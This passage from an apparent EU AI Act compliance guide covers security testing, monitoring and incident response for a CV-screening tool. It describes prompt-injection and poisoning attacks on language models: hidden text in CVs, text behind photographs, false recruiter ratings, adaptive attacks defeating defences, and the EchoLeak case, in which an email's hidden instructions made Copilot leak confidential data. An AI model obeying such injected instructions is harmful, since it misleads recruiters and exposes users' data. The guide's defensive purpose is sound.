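| Six kinds of hidden text in 50 CVs each | 50 for each kind | 5.8% for each kind |
| 30 CVs in ten nearly identical copies each | Perhaps only 30 | 9.5% |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make. A CV already on the shortlist cannot gain a place, so attacking it does not test this tolerance. In the third row, the company can still claim a limit of 1% for attackers who use the six kinds equally often, but it has no reason to expect attackers to do so.

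Even a true success rate of 1% may be too high. If 200 applicants try hidden text in a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. A language model's output also varies between runs, so an altered CV that succeeds in 5% of runs will probably fail in a single test. But an applicant who sends it to 20 vacancies has a 64% chance of at least one success.

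The calculation doesn't work at all when attackers learn from their failures. Suppose a tester reads how the company's filter works, makes 40 unsuccessful attempts and then finds a method that succeeds with 18 of the next 20 CVs. Including the original 300 attempts, the overall success rate is 18 out of 360, or 5%. That rate doesn't describe any actual attacker, because one who doesn't know the method fails almost every time, while one who has read about it online succeeds about 90% of the time.

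*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These were general defences and not complete recruitment tools, so the percentage does not carry over to the CV tool. But the result shows that a near-zero success rate against a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of security.

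The company should therefore report the upper limit for the kinds of attack in its fixed test. It should also report how much time, access and skill a determined tester needed to succeed, or how long one tried without success. A result such as "Two specialists who knew how the filter worked found no method in five days" is more informative about an adaptive attacker than "0 out of 300", although it gives no probability.

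If an attack succeeds even once, the tool fails to meet the tolerance assumed in this example. The company should then find out why the attack worked, rather than add more attempts until the success rate looks acceptable.

### Automated suites, human testers and outsiders

An automated test suite runs a stored collection of attacks. It is easy to repeat, so the company can run it on every new version and detect old weaknesses that have returned. It is poor at finding features that are harmless separately but dangerous together, for instance when a recruiter can paste an applicant's text into the tool's settings. Human testers are slower and their results are harder to reproduce, but they can investigate a strange response and consider what an applicant would gain from it.

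Whether tests are fixed or adaptive matters more than whether people or software run them. Nasr and colleagues used both human testers and automated methods that searched for attacks, and both got past defences that had resisted fixed collections of attacks. Automation can therefore do some of the exploratory work. People still have to decide what counts as a successful attack, because software may record that an applicant's score rose but fail to detect that the explanation revealed another applicant's address.

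Internal testers know the system and can start before it is finished. But they share the developers' assumptions, and a manager who wants to release the system may control their time. External testers are more independent, but on a short contract they can spend most of their time learning how the system works. Giving them the design documents and previous test results avoids this. It also makes the test stricter, since a real attacker may learn the same things from a former employee.

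A small provider could reasonably run an automated test suite on every version, an internal adaptive test for each important change and an external test before the first release. No outsider has to assess the CV tool before sale, so an external report may be the only evidence from someone who does not benefit from approving it. The company should define the scope and tolerances with the testers in advance, because it could otherwise exclude the file reader from the test and truthfully report that the testers found nothing.

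### When an attack harms one group

Poisoned data can create a bias that ordinary accuracy checks miss. Suppose the CV tool shortlists 80% of 300 qualified women and 80% of 400 qualified men. Thirty of the women are 55 or older. Someone then adds false recruiter ratings, and the retrained tool shortlists 12 of these 30 women instead of 24.

| Qualified applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody (700) | 80% | 78.3% |
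| Women (300) | 80% | 76% |
| Men (400) | 80% | 80% |
| Women aged 55 or older (30) | 80% | 40% |

The overall true positive rate falls by less than 2 points, and the measured gap between women and men is 4 points, within the register's tolerance of 5. Only the comparison for older women shows how serious the damage is. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2021) shows that data poisoning can lower a model's accuracy for chosen subgroups with little effect on everyone else.

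A test for poisoning should compare results for each group in the bias profile before and after the attack. With only 30 people in a group, small changes will go unnoticed, so the company should also investigate unusual patterns in the ratings. A rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer even if an outsider corrupted the tool.

Security measures can also disadvantage a group. Suppose a filter for hidden text wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 ordinary CVs and 18 of 300 CVs produced with assistive software, a rate 12 times as high. If the tool rejects every flagged CV, the filter may amount to discrimination against disabled applicants. Passing flagged CVs to a recruiter as plain text, with no mention of suspected cheating, would protect the score without excluding the applicant.

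### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft of 18282 is the first detailed European attempt to turn Article 15(5) into engineering requirements. DIN (2026) took public comments on it in Germany until 15 July. If the final standard is published in January 2027 as planned, and citation in the Official Journal takes as long as it did for the quality management standard, it will gain legal effect around mid-April 2027. That would give the CV company more than seven months before the high-risk rules apply.

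The draft covers only security problems specific to AI. Passwords, servers and networks remain subject to ordinary cybersecurity standards. The results of applying the draft are meant to go into the provider's existing risk management system, and the draft does not set up a separate one.

According to the contents list from iTeh Standards, the provider determines the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the work. For each of the five threats in the Act, the draft has separate requirements to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Applied to false recruiter ratings, these could mean:

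- accepting ratings only from verified accounts (prevent)
- looking for sudden changes in the ratings (detect)
- suspending retraining (respond)
- retraining the model from a clean copy (resolve)
- limiting how much one employer's ratings can influence the model (control)

The chapter on testing covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red teaming. It also discusses when in the life cycle to test, how much knowledge to assume an attacker has, and acceptance criteria. A provider that tests only against attackers who know nothing about its tool must at least address that assumption.

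The draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works well enough, but its principles leave considerable room for judgement. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that following it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. This flexibility is sensible in a field where defences quickly become outdated, but an authority will have to check whether providers are calling techniques unattainable when they are only expensive.

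The draft devotes only about a page to threats to generative AI, including large language models, although these may be the most important threats for the CV company, whose tool sends CVs to such a model. The draft also defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption from incidents, and a note refers to harm "to an organization", whereas Article 9 concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. A leaked prompt might therefore be rated as severe because it badly damages the company, even if it harms no applicant. Hidden text that deprives an honest applicant of an interview might be rated as minor because the company loses nothing. The company should therefore reassess severity before copying security ratings into its risk register.

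### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover attacks on AI?

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements (software and connected hardware). The 2026 amendment added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under this article, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk system covered by both laws is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act.

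There are three conditions. The first two, listed in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), are that the product meets the essential security requirements in Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act and that the manufacturer's processes meet those in Part II. The third is that the EU declaration of conformity under that Act demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

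The essential requirements are general, such as protecting the integrity of data, limiting the ways into a product and selling it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They do not mention data poisoning or prompt injection. A provider that read only the first two conditions could secure its servers thoroughly and still leave the CV tool open to hidden text in CVs submitted through the normal upload page.

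The third condition makes that reading hard to defend. A declaration cannot demonstrate the protection required by Article 15 if it does not cover the threats in Article 15(5). Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this view, since it states that the security risk assessment should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, so a clearer Article 42(3) would have been better.

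On this reading, Article 42(3) reduces duplicate paperwork but removes little testing. It also changes less than it seems to, because Article 12(1) already gave compliant products the same treatment. Taylor Wessing (2025) described how the EU tries to avoid double burdens by linking the security requirements of different laws. The accuracy and robustness requirements remain separate, so the CV company must still show that its tool copes with accidental errors.

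Some providers cannot use this route. If employers use the CV tool only through a web browser, it may be a pure online service outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If they install software that depends on the company's servers, that law is likely to cover both the software and the remote processing. Medical devices are outside that law because they have their own security requirements. For them, the amendment allows the Commission to limit overlapping AI Act duties where product law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how.

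According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for recruitment tools. Some of that Act's reporting duties start earlier. Its technical standards are at an early stage, and the first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A provider that plans to rely on Article 42(3) should prepare one set of security tests for both laws and organise it around the threats in Article 15(5), so that the evidence remains usable if the tool turns out to be outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

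## Monitoring after release and deciding when to test again

A test before release covers one version of the CV tool and one set of applicants. Afterwards the company retrains the model, employers advertise new kinds of jobs and applicants change how they write their CVs, so the old results become less reliable. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how those systems perform.

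### The monitoring system and its plan

The Act defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to gather relevant data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider must be able to use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and security. The monitoring may be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

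The provider bases its monitoring on a written plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which must exist before release, so the CV company must decide before its first sale what it will measure. A useful plan states each data source, how often the company will receive the data, which results require action and who must take it.

The Commission must issue guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act required it to adopt a binding implementing act with a template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* shows. A provider with good reasons can depart from guidance, but it has less certainty than under a binding act that an authority will accept its plan. The CV company should not wait for the template, because three months is too short to change what the tool records and renegotiate contracts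 with employers. Makers of medical devices and other products that already have a monitoring plan under EU product law can add the AI Act's elements to it. Banks and insurers can do the same for some of their systems.

Where relevant, monitoring must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update then makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may perform worse as a result, even though it hasn't changed, because its makers validated it on the old estimates. The same could happen if an employer fed the CV tool's scores into separate software that schedules interviews.

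### From logs to the risk register

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For the CV tool, a useful entry would contain the date, the versions of the tool and the language model, the job, the score, the shortlisting decision and any change the recruiter made.

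The information then passes through several hands:

1. The employer monitors the tool in the way the instructions for use describe and, where relevant, informs the company. If it has reason to believe that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also tell the market surveillance authority and stop using the tool.
2. The company combines the employers' figures with complaints, its own tests and published research.
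3. It compares the results with its risk register. Article 9 requires it to evaluate any risk that monitoring reveals, which may lead to a new rating, a new test or a new measure.

Suppose the logs show that recruiters deviated from the tool's ranking for 9% of vacancies in spring and 1% in autumn. In this invented example, the register lists such a drop as a reason to review the risk that recruiters follow the ranking without reading any CVs. The product manager would therefore repeat the exercise with misplaced CVs and record the result, even if no employer had complained.

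Employers have to inform the provider only "where relevant", and Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Neither provision clearly obliges employers to send monthly statistics, so the company should require them in its contracts. It also needs figures for each group, which the logs may not contain. Employers can report totals by sex and age fairly easily. For ethnic origin or disability, the deletion rule in Article 4a makes continuous data collection hard to justify, and a new sample once a year is more realistic.

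Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is short for recruitment. If an employer takes three months to fill a post and the new employee has six months' probation, the log of the original decision may be gone before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Data protection law limits how long the company can keep individual records, but the company can keep anonymous totals for each system version, type of job and group.

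### Events that should trigger a new test

The Act sets no fixed interval for repeating tests on high-risk systems. Article 17 leaves the frequency to the provider, which has to write it down. A calendar alone would be a poor guide, because a tool might change five times in one quarter and not at all in the next. The CV company could instead link its tests to events:

| Trigger | Bias tests to repeat | Security tests to repeat |
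|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model | Compare true positive rates for every group in the bias profile, using new CVs | Check the new training data for poisoning; repeat the hidden-text test |
| The supplier updates the language model | Matched-input test, comparison of explanations, then the full group comparison | Prompt injection, including attempts by a tester who adapts; leaks of personal data |
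| A new group of users, such as employers in another country | Group comparison on local CVs, with names and groups suited to that market | Injections in the new language; new file formats; access rights |
| Drift in inputs | Group comparison on recent CVs, starting with the groups whose CVs changed most | Hidden-text test, if many CVs suddenly share unusual wording or formatting |
| Complaints of unfair treatment | Rescore the CV with the group signal changed; review other rejections from that group | Check the logs for tampering |
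| A newly published vulnerability | Group comparison after the fix, because a new filter may affect some groups more | The published attack and variations on it |
| A change in the law, or an important ruling | Add any newly protected group; judge existing results by the new rule | Only those that the new rule affects |

These events prompt a new test only if somebody notices them, and gradual changes are easy to miss. It is therefore sensible to run the full set of tests once a year, even if nothing on the list has happened.

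Drift means that the conditions in which a system works move away from those in which its provider tested it. Lenders often measure drift in inputs with the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of cases in each category:

Index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose the share of applicants with a career break doubles from 10% to 20%. The index is 0.1 × ln(2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8 / 0.9), or about 0.08, which counts as little change even though the share of applicants exposed to a career-break penalty has doubled. The company should therefore monitor the features that matter most for particular groups as well as the overall index.

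Measuring inputs cannot detect a change in what makes an applicant qualified. If employers move to new accounting software, experience with the old program becomes less useful, but CVs may look the same as before. Detecting this change requires information on how applicants later perform at work.

### Rejected applicants and missing outcomes

Before release, a panel read every CV in the company's test. In normal use, employers never see a rejected applicant do the job, just as a lender never sees whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan, so nobody can calculate the true positive rate. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem.

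The figures employers do have can be misleading. If the tool starts to score women more harshly, those who still reach the shortlist will be unusually strong candidates. They will do well at interview, so the employer's records may suggest that the tool is getting better at assessing women.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel reads a random sample of rejected applications | An estimate of the true positive rate | Takes many hours, and the panel may share the tool's prejudices |
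| Employers interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random | Evidence from interviews and later work | Expensive, so the numbers stay small |
| The company compares employers with strict and lenient cut-offs | Evidence on applicants whom only lenient employers consider | Assumes that the employers attract similar applicants |
| The company asks rejected applicants about their later careers | Outcomes at other employers | Many will not reply, and other employers may discriminate too |
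| The company repeats the matched-input test | A quick check that needs no outcomes | Covers only the signals that the test changes |

The panel is probably the best choice for regular use. In this invented example, 10,000 women apply in a year and the tool shortlists 3,000 of them, of whom 2,300 are qualified. Panel members who cannot see the scores read 400 of the 7,000 rejected applications and judge 40 of them to be qualified. That is 10%, which implies that the tool missed about 700 qualified women:

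Estimated true positive rate = 2,300 / (2,300 + 700) = 77%

Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere between about 72% and 82%. If the company samples rejected men in the same way, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, which is too wide to check a 5-point tolerance. Reading 1,600 applications from each sex would halve the margin but take roughly 270 hours at five minutes each. The company can save time by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where most of the missed candidates are likely to be, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still read some of the lowest-scoring CVs, since a badly biased model could have given qualified people very low scores.

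### False alarms

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm, just as comparing many groups at once does. Suppose the company checks six groups every quarter and treats any gap that is significant at the 5% level as an alarm. That makes 24 checks a year. If they are independent and the tool treats every group equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^24 = 0.71

In reality the groups overlap, because older women are also women, so the figure will be somewhat lower. But staff who investigate one false alarm after another may soon stop taking them seriously.

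The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so a result counts only if it is significant at about the 0.2% level. A better rule for the CV company is to draw a new sample of the same size immediately whenever a result is significant at the 5% level, and to declare a problem only if the new sample also shows a significant gap in the same direction.

The table compares the rules when the true gap is about 7 points and all samples are independent. A single check with 490 qualified people in each group would detect a gap of this size 80% of the time.

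| Rule | At least one false alarm in a year | Real gap missed in one quarter | Real gap missed all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every result at the 5% level | 71% | 20% | Under 1% |
| Divide the 5% by 24 | 5% | 61% | 14% |
| Confirm with a fresh sample | 3% | 36% | 2% |

Confirmation raises the chance of missing a real gap in any one quarter from 20% to 36%. The company will also pay for about 1.2 unnecessary follow-up samples a year, triggered by chance alone. In return, it hardly ever acts on a false alarm, and it misses far fewer real problems than it would with the Bonferroni correction.

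The company should act without waiting for the second sample if a measured gap is very large or an engineer finds that the model has started to penalise career breaks again. The annual test should still use equivalence testing, because a quarter without an alarm does not prove that the tool is within its tolerance. Few providers will find 490 qualified members of every group each quarter, so for small groups one annual check with enough people is better than four quarterly checks with too few.

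### Feedback loops

Bias can also grow when a system influences the data its next version learns from. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac simulated this by giving police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, to a published algorithm that predicts where crime will occur. Survey data suggested that people of different races used drugs at similar rates, but the police had recorded most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the places they visited, and added those cases to the records. The predictions for those places rose further above those for the rest of the city, although underlying crime had not changed.

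A recruitment tool can create a similar loop. Suppose its first version shortlists 80% of qualified men and 76% of qualified women, a gap within the 5-point tolerance. The company trains each new version on the people the previous one shortlisted, and each time the women's rate falls by a twentieth of its previous value while the men's stays the same. Over the next four versions, the women's rate falls to 72%, 69%, 65% and 62%. The gap is now 18 points, although the women's rate never fell by more than 4 points from one version to the next. Real loops may be weaker or die out, but the example shows why the company should compare every version with the original tolerance as well as with the previous version.

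Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible" in systems that continue to learn after release. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that engineers retrain by hand and release as a new version may not fit that description. This makes little practical difference, because Article 10 requires the CV company to examine its training data for the same kind of loop.

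The most direct remedy is to train on something other than the tool's own choices, such as the panel's judgements on a random sample that includes rejected applicants. Another is to select some applicants to learn about them. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman built a CV-screening algorithm that favours candidates whose quality is uncertain. On data from a large American company, the candidates it chose were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company's own process selected. Conventional algorithms also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Hiring rates are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend on the same employer's decisions. A European provider would have to avoid using sex or ethnic origin to decide who gets the extra chance, because that could be direct discrimination.

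### When a change requires a new conformity assessment

Retraining, fixes and model updates change the system that the provider originally assessed. Most of these changes require new tests, but only a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose.

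The definition in Article 3 covers only changes that actually affect compliance. Recital 128 is broader, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and almost any retraining could. The article should prevail over the recital, but the company can't know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the new version.

It is also unclear whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification. Removing the career-break penalty affects how well the tool meets the bias requirements. Schnurr points to the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, where the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under that approach, a change that only improves the tool would not be substantial. This makes sense, because otherwise providers would have a reason to leave known problems unfixed.

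Providers can avoid many new assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider has "pre-determined" and documented them. The general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that were "foreseen or planned", so other systems should be treated similarly. The CV company could plan to retrain its system every quarter on the latest applications of the same kind, with no new features. It would release a new version only if every group stayed within its tolerance and the security tests passed. The instructions for use must also describe these planned changes.

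Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but it has to be specific enough to assess. A statement that the company may replace the language model with any better one should not count as a plan, because it does not define what the new model will do. If employers can change the scoring weights or lower the cut-off, the company should likewise fix the permitted range and test its extremes before release.

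For a recruitment tool, the new assessment is another internal check. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, the provider must carry it out even if only existing customers will use the modified version. The Blue Guide does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected, which may reduce the work. However, such aspects are hard to identify when the change replaces the language model on which a tool is based.

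### Three changes to the CV tool

Quarterly retraining is not a substantial modification if the company follows its plan and the results stay within the limits. If the new version has an 8-point gap between qualified women and men, it falls outside the plan and does not meet the company's own criteria. The company should keep the old version in use and find the cause of the gap.

Using the tool to choose existing staff for promotion is almost certainly a substantial modification if the company assessed it only for recruitment. Promotion is a separate purpose, and the tool would need data, such as performance reviews, on which nobody has validated it. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a retailer that makes this change and also starts analysing video recordings. An employer that makes the change without the company becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25. Extending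 the tool from shop assistants to every job the retailer advertises is less clearly a substantial modification, because the purpose is still recruitment. It probably would be one if the company had assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs, since the tool might treat groups differently when it assesses managers.

The hardest case is an unannounced update by the supplier. Suppose the company scores the same 200 CVs every week and compares the decisions with a stored set. About 12 decisions usually differ because the model's output varies. One week 31 differ, and the company learns that the AI laboratory has replaced the model behind the same product name. The change was unplanned, and the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3 does not require the provider to make the change itself, so whether this one is substantial depends on the test results. If the tool now finds 70% of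 qualified women instead of 78%, while the rate for men remains at 79%, the change affects compliance and the updated tool needs a new assessment. Until then the company should return to the old model, or suspend the tool if the laboratory no longer offers that model. If all the results stay within their tolerances, the change is not substantial, and the company should record the evidence.

Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make the laboratory the provider of a recruitment tool it may not know about. The more sensible reading is that the laboratory changed its own model and the CV company remains responsible for the tool it sells. The company can avoid most of the problem with a contract that fixes the model version.

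According to Schnurr, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Schnurr wanted them to leave routine updates outside the rules so that providers would not be afraid to improve their systems. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the project from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach. Schnurr also warns that many small updates could together amount to a substantial modification, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch this, weighed against the extra work. The example of the five retrained versions strongly supports such a check. The CV company could do this during the annual test by comparing the current version with the one it originally assessed.

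## Responding to a vulnerability or incident found in use

Monitoring won't catch every fault in the CV tool, and the company will learn of some only because an outsider reports them. Suppose that in spring 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, a security researcher writes to the company. The researcher has found that text hidden behind a photograph in a CV raises the CV's score. The figures in this example are invented.

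### Receiving and reproducing the report

The company is more likely to hear of a weakness early if it publishes a contact address, answers within a few days and promises not to sue people who test in good faith. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of the products it covers to have such an address and a policy on coordinated disclosure. Under such a policy, the finder usually keeps the details private while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Rejected applicants also need a way to report problems, because someone who suspects discrimination is unlikely to describe it as a vulnerability.

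Engineers then try to reproduce the finding on a separate copy of the same version. They take 40 CVs that the tool rejects, add the hidden text and score each one several times, because the language model's output varies. Fourteen of the altered CVs reach the shortlist in most runs, while the originals almost never do. The company's earlier test of 300 CVs missed this because it included white text and tiny text but no text hidden behind a picture.

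Before changing anything, the company saves a copy of the tool, the researcher's file and the logs. It also suspends the routine deletion of relevant logs, which might otherwise remove some of them after six months.

### Judging severity and limiting the harm

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a weakness from 0 to 10. The rating depends mainly on how easy the weakness is to exploit and how far it exposes, alters or blocks access to data. It doesn't measure what an honest applicant loses, so the company also has to use the severity scale in its own risk register.

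This attack requires only a word processor. If an employer interviews a fixed number of people, each place gained by cheating takes an interview from someone else. The company searches the CVs it still holds and finds 11 with text behind a photograph, four of which reached a shortlist. It leaves the severity at medium but raises the likelihood from medium to high. Some of the 11 applicants may have unknowingly used a template with leftover text, so the company should rescore their CVs without the hidden text and not accuse them of cheating.

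The company could suspend the tool until it has a fix, but recruiters would then have to read every application. It could instead have someone compare the text the tool read with the visible page for each shortlisted CV that contains a picture. This check can start the same day and leaves the software unchanged.

### Corrective action under Article 20

Article 20 of the AI Act applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act. The provider must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall stops existing customers from using the system. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative.

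Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security, and no system can resist every attack, so a single successful attack does not prove that a system breaks the Act. But the CV company's own standard was that no CV should gain a place through hidden text. The tool did not meet that standard, so the company has reason to consider it non-compliant.

Article 20(2) adds duties if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The provider must then immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authority. Four undeserved places on shortlists arguably fall below that level, but a fault that shut out applicants of one ethnic origin would clearly exceed it.

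Article 20 requires corrective action "immediately", which is hard to reconcile with careful testing. The sensible reading is that the company must contain the harm at once and release a lasting fix as soon as testing is complete, since an untested fix could put the system in breach of another requirement. Breaching Article 20 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, because that fine applies to breaches of Article 16, which includes the duty to take corrective action.

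### The filter and the bias test

The company first tries a filter that deletes any text it classifies as invisible from each CV before the model scores it. The filter stops the attack in all 40 CVs and in the variations the testers try. The company then runs its bias test on 2,000 stored CVs from qualified applicants, with and without the filter. Of these, 400 have a foreign format, meaning a layout common in another country.

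| Qualified applicants shortlisted | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-format CVs (400) | 312 (78%) | 284 (71%) |
| Other CVs (1,600) | 1,264 (79%) | 1,248 (78%) |
| All CVs (2,000) | 1,576 (79%) | 1,532 (77%) |
| Gap | 1 point | 7 points |

Many of the foreign-format CVs place text boxes over pictures or coloured panels. The filter mistakes some of this text for hidden text and deletes parts of people's work history. Overall accuracy falls by about 2 points, which the company might accept in exchange for better security. But the gap between groups now exceeds the 5-point tolerance, which the company would miss if it checked only overall accuracy.

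The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gap is about 2 to 12 points, so the true gap could be within the tolerance. The evidence about the filter is much stronger, because the company scored the same CVs with and without it. If no CV gained a place, 7% of the foreign-format applicants and 1% of the others lost a place because of the filter. The difference is 6 points, with an interval of about 3.5 to 8.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

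Article 9(4) requires providers to consider such interactions between the Act's requirements. If the company installed the filter as it stands, the change might also count as a substantial modification, because it was unplanned and would affect compliance.

### Comparing the remaining options

| Option | Effect on the attack | Effect on foreign-format CVs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | Stops it | Gap of 7 points | Fails the company's own tolerance |
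| Remove the filter | Lets it work again | Gap of 1 point | Honest applicants lose places |
| Keep the filter and lower the cut-off for foreign-format CVs | Stops it | Can close the gap on average | Helps people whose CVs the filter read correctly and may not help those whose work history it deleted |
| Keep the filter and have a person read every CV it changes | Stops it if the reader sees only the visible page | Should restore most of the lost places | Takes staff time, and readers have biases too |
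| Score an image of the page instead of the text in the file | Removes the cause | Unknown until tested | Takes weeks to build and may misread unusual fonts |
| Suspend the tool | Ends it | No gap caused by the tool | Recruiters must read everything |

Keeping the filter would be hard to defend in court. People who use a foreign layout are more likely to have a minority ethnic origin, so the filter could discriminate indirectly even though layout is not itself a protected characteristic. Security is a legitimate aim, but the filter is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work, and the table lists alternatives.

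The company could combine two of the options. For now, it would use the filter and have trained staff read the CVs that the filter changes, while engineers build the version that scores an image of each page. If the filter changes 12% of foreign-format CVs and 2% of others, and a fifth of 10,000 applications have a foreign format, staff would have to read 400 CVs, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each.

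The company needs to test the new version again for both security and bias. For security, the testers add text that a computer can read in an image but a human would overlook, such as pale grey on white. For bias, the company uses another 2,000 CVs with the same mix of formats, because it chose the fix after studying the first set. The tool shortlists 77% of qualified applicants with foreign-format CVs and 78% of the rest. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −2.9 to 4.9 points, which just passes the equivalence test. The 95% interval reaches 5.6 points and would fail, so the company must be able to show that it chose the 90% interval beforehand. It also has to repeat the comparisons for the other groups in its bias profile.

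### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A real case from 2025 also involved hidden instructions and took more than one attempt to fix. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a customer's emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and pass some of that material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

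Microsoft had several defences against this, including a filter for injected instructions and limits on links and outside addresses. The researchers got past each one and combined the methods into a single attack, which they named EchoLeak. A company that tests each safeguard separately could easily miss this kind of combined attack.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told *Fortune* that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the flaw in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and said it had affected no customers. Five months is longer than the 90 days many researchers allow before they publish. Gruss said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so Aim first had to explain it to the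 right teams at Microsoft.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

A single event can require reports to several authorities under different laws. The AI Act deadlines below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The Cyber Resilience Act deadlines come from *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

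| Event | Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to the market surveillance authority where it occurred | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after becoming aware |
| Serious incident involving a death | AI Act, Article 73 | As above | Immediately once a causal link is established or suspected, and at most 10 days after becoming aware |
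| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Act, Article 73 | As above | Immediately, and at most 2 days after becoming aware |
| Unacceptable risk found in a non-compliant system | AI Act, Article 20 | Provider to the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to the national security response team and ENISA | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours, final report at most 14 days after a fix is available |
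| Severe security incident | Cyber Resilience Act | As above | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notification |
| Personal data breach | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Data controller to the data protection authority, and to the people affected if the risk to them is high | Authority: within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely; people affected: without undue delay |

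The definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) covers harm to life or health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

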